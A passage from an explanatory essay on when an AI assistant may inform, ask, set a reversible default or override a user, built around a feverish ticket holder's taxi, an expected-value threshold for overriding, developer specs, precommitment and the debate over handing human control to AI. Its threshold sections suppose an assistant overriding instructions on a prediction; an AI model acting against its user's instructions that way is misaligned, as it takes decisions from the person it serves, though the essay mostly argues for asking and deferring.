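Two earlier surveys by the same researchers suggest that reflection is popular because people assume their idealised selves agree with them, and so expect to give up nothing by deferring to those selves. The surveys asked about ways for society to settle moral disagreements, including democracy, debates between well-intentioned experts and thinking for a long time. On average, participants expected each method to lead to the view they already held.

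The researchers therefore asked people to suppose that the process reached the opposite of their own opinion on abortion. People still supported most of the methods, but no longer supported agreement among friends and family. This is better evidence that people would really defer, though accepting defeat is easier in a questionnaire than in life. In the first survey, also reported in the workshop paper *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, a substantial fraction of people said that their moral beliefs would stay the same even if they changed their minds about facts that seem relevant, such as whether a fetus is conscious.

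Support also fell when smart, benevolent AIs did the reflecting instead of humans. This seems to conflict with the later survey, in which the most popular instruction gave the AI the most room to judge for itself. According to the summary, the difference may be mostly noise, or it may come from the setting, since the earlier question described a world in which AIs made all the decisions.

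## When an AI may inform, ask or override

Suppose the assistant predicts that the ticket holder would call her plan a mistake. It could send her a message or cancel her taxi. If the prediction is wrong, she loses a few seconds reading the message, but a cancelled taxi makes her miss the concert. The more of the decision an assistant makes for her, the stronger its evidence should be that she would endorse the correction.

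### A ladder of interventions

| Rung | With the ticket holder | Evidence of endorsement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Orders the taxi without comment | None |
| Inform | Tells her the venue gives refunds until noon | None, if the fact is true and bears on her plan |
| Ask | Asks what she would do with a free ticket, and whether she still wants the taxi | A sign that her choice may conflict with a standard she holds |
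| Set a reversible default | Books the taxi so that it lapses unless she confirms, and tells her so | Evidence about her in particular that she would probably want this |
| Override | Cancels the taxi against her instruction | An earlier instruction that plainly covers the case, or near certainty when there is no time to ask |

If she says she was being silly and asks the assistant to cancel, the assistant is just following a new instruction. Overrides are difficult when she hasn't agreed at the time and the assistant relies on a prediction or on something she said earlier.

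The ladder ranks interventions by how much of the decision they leave to the person, not by how strongly they influence her. In the experiment by Small and colleagues, a short lesson halved donations to Rokia, even though the researchers only informed people and let them decide how much to give. An assistant informing someone about a contestable norm, such as ignoring sunk costs, should therefore include the case against it, but it can state a plain fact, such as the refund deadline, without a counterargument.

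Silence is often the right choice. If the ticket holder had ordered a taxi without mentioning the money, the assistant would have had no sign of an error. Even when it sees a sign, it might not mention a small error, because a person who hears about her biases ten times a day will stop listening.

### A threshold for acting unasked

A simple calculation shows how likely endorsement has to be before an assistant overrides someone. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured most of the quantities in it. Let *p* be the chance that the person would endorse the correction, *b* what she gains from a correction she endorses, and *c* what she loses from one she does not. Doing nothing, which here means following her instruction, counts as zero. Overriding is then worth on average

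*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is greater than zero when *p*(*b* + *c*) is greater than *c*, so overriding beats doing nothing when

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If an unwanted correction does three times as much harm as a welcome one does good, then *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and the threshold is 0.75. Most of the revision experiments found lower rates, including 47 percent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. The rates for two of their six rules exceeded 75 percent, but neither did once the control rate was subtracted.

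The assistant can also ask, which has a downside *k* in lost time and annoyance. If it then corrects only those who agree, asking is worth *pb* − *k*. Asking is better than overriding when *k* is below (1 − *p*)*c*, and better than doing nothing when *k* is below *pb*. The table shows the average value of each option when *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and *k* = 0.1.

| Chance of endorsement | Do nothing | Override | Ask |
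|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0 | −1.92 | 0.17 |
| 47% | 0 | −1.12 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 98% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

With these numbers, overriding beats asking only when *p* exceeds 1 − *k*/*c*, or about 0.97. The threshold of 0.75 therefore applies only when asking is impossible or very burdensome.

John Stuart Mill described such a case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that an onlooker knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the onlooker could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. In the calculation, *p* is close to 1, *b* is enormous and asking would take too long. Mill added that if the harm is only possible, the onlooker should warn the man and let him decide. Similarly, an assistant that sees its user's savings being transferred to a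 known fraudster's account might hold the payment for an hour while it tries to reach her.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that asking produces an honest answer. If 50 out of 100 people would want a correction after hearing both sides, asking fairly produces a total gain of 50, before subtracting the burden of asking. If a one-sided question also persuades 20 of the others, who each lose 3, the total is 50 − 60 = −10, which is worse than saying nothing.

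Frequent questions also lower the quality of the answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, asking users to confirm trivial steps could teach them to approve everything automatically. A user who is asked about every purchase may say yes each time without reflecting.

Some people mind when others decide for them, even if they agree with the decision. If a person is worse off by *d* whenever the assistant acts unasked, the threshold rises to (*c* + *d*)/(*b* + *c*). With *d* = 0.5 it is 87.5 percent. If *d* is greater than *b*, no probability is high enough, because an override would leave her worse off even if she were certain to agree with it. For the same reason, *p* has to be the chance that she wants the correction, and the traveller who avoids row 13 does not want it.

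The calculation is also more permissive than the endorsement test. Suppose a company's assistant applies the calculation to a million people when *p* is 80 percent. The average result is positive, but the assistant overrules 200,000 people who would have refused. Under the endorsement test, it may correct only those who would agree, and their gains don't permit it to correct anyone else. So passing the threshold is at most a minimum condition for overriding someone. The assistant could also make an override look justified by choosing convenient values for *b* and *c*, so those values should come from the person wherever possible.

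### Defaults that can be undone

A reversible default reduces the harm of a wrong guess, but only if the person notices it. Suppose she notices an unwanted default in time with probability *q* and undoes it at a cost *u*. An unwanted correction then costs her on average

*qu* + (1 − *q*)*c*.

With *c* = 3, *u* = 0.2 and a 90 percent chance of noticing, this comes to 0.48, and the threshold for setting the default falls from 75 to about 32 percent. If she notices only half the time, the value is 1.6 and the threshold is about 62 percent. A clear notice can therefore matter as much as an easy way to undo the change.

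If a user leaves a default unchanged, the assistant should not count that as an endorsement. She may have missed the notice, put off dealing with it or, like Mary with her health plan, come to like whatever she was given.

### The concert again

On the afternoon of the concert, the assistant has little idea what the ticket holder would decide after hearing both sides, so it might put *p* at 0.5. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, cancelling her taxi is worth −1 on average. Asking her is worth 0.45, after subtracting perhaps 0.05 for the trouble of a short message.

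By six she is asleep, and the taxi firm wants a confirmation within fifteen minutes. If the harm of waking a feverish person is 0.4, the value of asking is only 0.1. But the firm allows free cancellation until seven, so the assistant can confirm the taxi now and ask her at a quarter to seven. She would have to get up then anyway, so a message would again disturb her little, and in the meantime the assistant has followed her instruction. Letting the booking lapse would be riskier, since she might not find another taxi on a busy evening.

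If she says at a quarter to seven that she still wants to go, the taxi comes. The assistant has already told her that the money is gone and asked her about it, so more messages would only pressure her.

### What developers tell their systems

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models mostly to inform or ask rather than override. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it her way. If it notices other bugs, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them. It should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what she "really" wants.

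The constitution's phrase "would endorse on reflection" comes from a passage about reliance. Someone who asks Claude for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, and Claude can accept this dependence. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. In this passage, Claude's prediction of what she would endorse limits how far it should let her depend on it, but gives it no authority to correct her choices. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, treats idealised selves as advisers with no automatic authority.

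OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 put a firmer limit on action. Before a long task, the assistant and the user had to share an understanding of what the assistant could do, what it could spend and when it had to check with her. It could not exceed these limits even if doing so seemed to be in her best interest. If a user asked it to clean up her email, for example, it was supposed to offer to archive old promotions instead of deleting them, and to show her a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. It could advise her about a difficult colleague but never message the colleague on its own initiative.

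OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. This makes predicted endorsement more important, and the new Spec covers it directly in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI wants its model, now called GPT, to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, GPT can raise this and help her reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what she might decide as a decision she has already made.

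That last instruction means GPT may not override the user only because it predicts she would endorse the override, however confident the prediction. GPT may use the prediction to decide whether to speak up, but the user decides what happens to the email. This rule is stricter than the threshold calculation and closer to how an AI would have to apply the test in practice, since it can never be certain what she would say.

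Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as letting people make their own mistakes after a warning. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, because waiting an hour does almost no harm and few people would object to the question. An email the user has to send within five minutes, or one she has been afraid to send for years, would be harder.

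The update also weakened one protection by letting users explicitly switch off the guidance on controlling side effects, which they previously could not change. In the 2025 version, this guidance favoured reversible actions. A user who finds confirmations tedious can now avoid them, but she may switch them off without thinking about the one action she would have wanted to stop.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

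### Consent given in advance

A person can authorise an assistant beforehand to do more than it otherwise may. She may do this simply to save herself trouble, for example by setting a rule that it always choose the cheapest electricity tariff. She can take the choice back whenever she likes.

A user's consent to a rule is a weak guide to what she would want in a particular case. When participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment saw that a choice broke a rule they had accepted, they kept the choice about half the time. An assistant that silently applied the rule would have overruled the choices they kept. An assistant should therefore report what it has done under a standing rule and treat an objection as a reason to stop.

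People also consent in advance to help themselves resist a temptation they expect to feel. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. His consent would be useless if he could withdraw it while he was being tempted. The gamblers who lock themselves out of their betting accounts want the same kind of help.

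When the person later refuses, the assistant has to choose between two of her decisions. She made the earlier one calmly and foresaw that she would object. But the person who objects now will have to live with the result, and she may know something she didn't know then. Suppose the ticket holder asked the assistant a month ago to stop her from going out ill just because she had paid for a ticket. If she now says that her sister is unexpectedly in town and will be at the concert, the old instruction no longer covers the case, because it was only about the money. She may be making an excuse, but the assistant has no good way to tell.

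A person's later self may be wiser than the earlier one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he loses his ideals and asks her to. Odysseus, tied to the mast, is under a spell that will pass within the hour, and he will then be glad of the ropes. The older nobleman, however, may have thought for twenty years and sincerely changed his mind. His wife must either betray the young man who trusted her or enforce the values of someone who, in the sense that mattered to him, no longer exists.

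Reflective endorsement does not settle this conflict, because both the young nobleman and the old one endorse their decisions on reflection. It works better for temptations that come and go, because the person can say both before and afterwards whether she endorses the restraint. An assistant can record these answers and so rely on her own verdicts instead of other people's. If it has held her to her rule five times and she was glad of it four times, her endorsement rate is 80 percent, though five occasions are too few to make that figure reliable.

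A delay is often a good compromise. A gambler who asks to unlock his account could have to wait a day and ask again, which gives the craving time to pass and still lets him decide. This would not work for the concert, which will be over by tomorrow. The ticket holder could instead consent to something milder by writing, "Until June, if I'm ill and want to go out because I've paid, hold the taxi for ten minutes and show me this note." The instruction has a trigger, a limit on what the assistant may do and an end date. The 2025 Model Spec called for similar details in its records of what an assistant could do, including a maximum cost and a time at which the assistant had to stop until the user renewed her permission.

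An assistant should require clearer consent for stronger restraint. A casual "don't let me do that again" is enough to justify a reminder, but hardly enough to justify locking someone out of her bank account. She should also know in advance how to get out of the arrangement, and another person should be able to release her if it goes wrong.

### Facts and other people

Whether someone is wrong about a plain fact doesn't depend on whether they would endorse the correction. If a patient believes that two 500-milligram tablets contain 500 milligrams in total, the assistant should correct her without waiting for evidence that she would agree. If she rejects the correction, the assistant still shouldn't affirm the false belief, and it can refuse to help with a dangerous dose.

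Endorsement also fails as a test when the bias harms other people. Suppose a recruiter gives lower marks to applicants with foreign names. An assistant shows him two identical applications that he scored differently, and he replies that he has thought about it and stands by both scores. Under the test, this is an intentional violation, so the assistant should leave the scores alone. But the recruiter cannot consent on behalf of the applicants, who lose the job. The same problem arises with a judge whose sentences rise with whatever number the prosecutor mentions. She may sincerely defend each sentence, but she cannot consent on behalf of a defendant who spends an extra year in prison.

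The assistant can point out the pattern, decline to rank applicants by name and keep an accurate record that an authorised auditor can inspect. The bias doesn't justify secretly changing the recruiter's scores or the judge's sentence. Companies, courts and regulators have procedures for dealing with such errors, and an AI that corrected them on its own would bypass those procedures. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec likewise barred its models from appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality.

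In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different standard for such cases. They argue that preferences represent human values poorly, and that developers should instead align an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on these norms. A recruiter's assistant would then follow standards that applicants and employers could both accept, and the recruiter's approval of his own bias would carry little weight.

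An AI may need to treat the same bias differently depending on the person's role. The ticket holder is free to spend her own evening honouring a sunk cost. But she may also be treasurer of a club and want to put another $5,000 into a failing building project because the members have already spent $20,000. Her dislike of waste does not justify this, because the money belongs to the members and she must spend it for their benefit. An assistant could therefore accept her decision about the taxi after one question, but insist that she show the members the case for stopping the project.

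Even going to the concert affects other people, because she has a heavy cold and will sit among strangers for two hours. She can endorse her own risk of feeling miserable, but not their risk of catching the cold. The assistant can reasonably mention this, although most people would still leave the decision to her.

It matters who writes the standards for a role. Recruiters had professional norms long before AI, and some were discriminatory. To prevent this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require that everyone affected agree on the standards, but the people with the most at stake, such as applicants who never got an interview, are often hard to bring into the negotiation.

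### People who cannot reflect

A small child, an unconscious patient and a person with advanced dementia cannot reflect on a correction and say whether they endorse it. If the test required their endorsement now, nobody could correct their mistakes. A parent who stops a three-year-old from running into the road acts for the child's welfare without waiting for her endorsement, and may hope that she will agree when she is older.

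Adults who have lost the ability to reflect have often expressed wishes beforehand, but these can conflict with how they live now. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes a person formed about her life while competent should govern her care after she develops dementia. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this can sacrifice a patient who is content now to values she no longer understands or holds. An AI that relies on predicting what such a patient would once have said adopts Dworkin's position without defending it.

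The assistant should therefore give its prediction, with the evidence behind it, to the relative or doctor who has the authority to decide. That person can weigh it against what the patient seems to want now. If the condition is temporary, waiting is usually better. Someone who is drunk can judge much better the next day, so the assistant can postpone anything hard to reverse.

A heavy cold is far less serious than any of this. The ticket holder may be tired and irritable, but an assistant that treated her as incompetent whenever she was unwell could override her almost at will.

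### Groups that disagree

If 60 members of a club want their assistant to warn them about sunk costs and 40 do not, the assistant can warn only the 60. Such personal settings avoid the disagreement, but they do not help when the club has to decide whether to abandon its building project, or when a company trains one model for millions of people who disagree about what counts as a mistake.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), argues that AI developers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, and that they do not need to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Endorsement then applies to how a correction is chosen, so the 40 club members may accept the procedure by which the club decided to adopt a correction while still rejecting the correction itself.

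Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate, since people from many traditions support them. But a consensus this broad covers only a few basic matters and doesn't help with sunk costs or lotteries.

Another way is to ask what principles people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they do not know their own position in society. Someone behind the veil would not know whether she would welcome a correction or resent it. If she cared only about the average result, she would allow overriding exactly when *p* exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*), so the threshold rule is one possible agreement between such people. If she worried more about being one of those who resent it, she would demand a higher threshold or insist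 that the assistant ask. But this agreement is hypothetical, and an AI that works out what people would choose behind the veil faces the same difficulties as one that consults a person's idealised self.

Gabriel's third possibility is to combine people's actual views through voting, discussion or other methods from social choice theory. Any agreement is real, but the result depends on who takes part and how votes are counted. A majority could also endorse a correction that falls mainly on a minority, so the group would need to protect some personal decisions from the vote.

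OpenAI keeps its models out of this kind of judgment. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If the models obeyed only instructions that fitted OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would settle moral questions for very many people. In a 2023 survey by Landgrebe and colleagues, however, Americans most liked the idea of an AI that did what it thought best for society. OpenAI's rule protects people who disagree with the AI, but it leaves the public to decide through other institutions what the AI should do when people's wishes conflict.

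In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about a much larger transfer of decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the report said that some people inside Anthropic were sympathetic to the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

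Castro distinguishes between AI that governs people and AI that does more of their work. An individual's endorsement can justify giving AI much of that work. The ticket holder can hand over her calendar today and take it back next week if she dislikes the result. She cannot consent on her neighbours' behalf to being governed by an AI, and even a unanimous vote would bind people who are not yet born, much as the young nobleman tried to bind his older self. A transfer of government might also be impossible to undo. If a mistaken transfer did 99 times as much harm as a successful one did good, the threshold for going ahead would be a 99 percent chance of success, and no experiment on endorsement has produced evidence that could support that figure.
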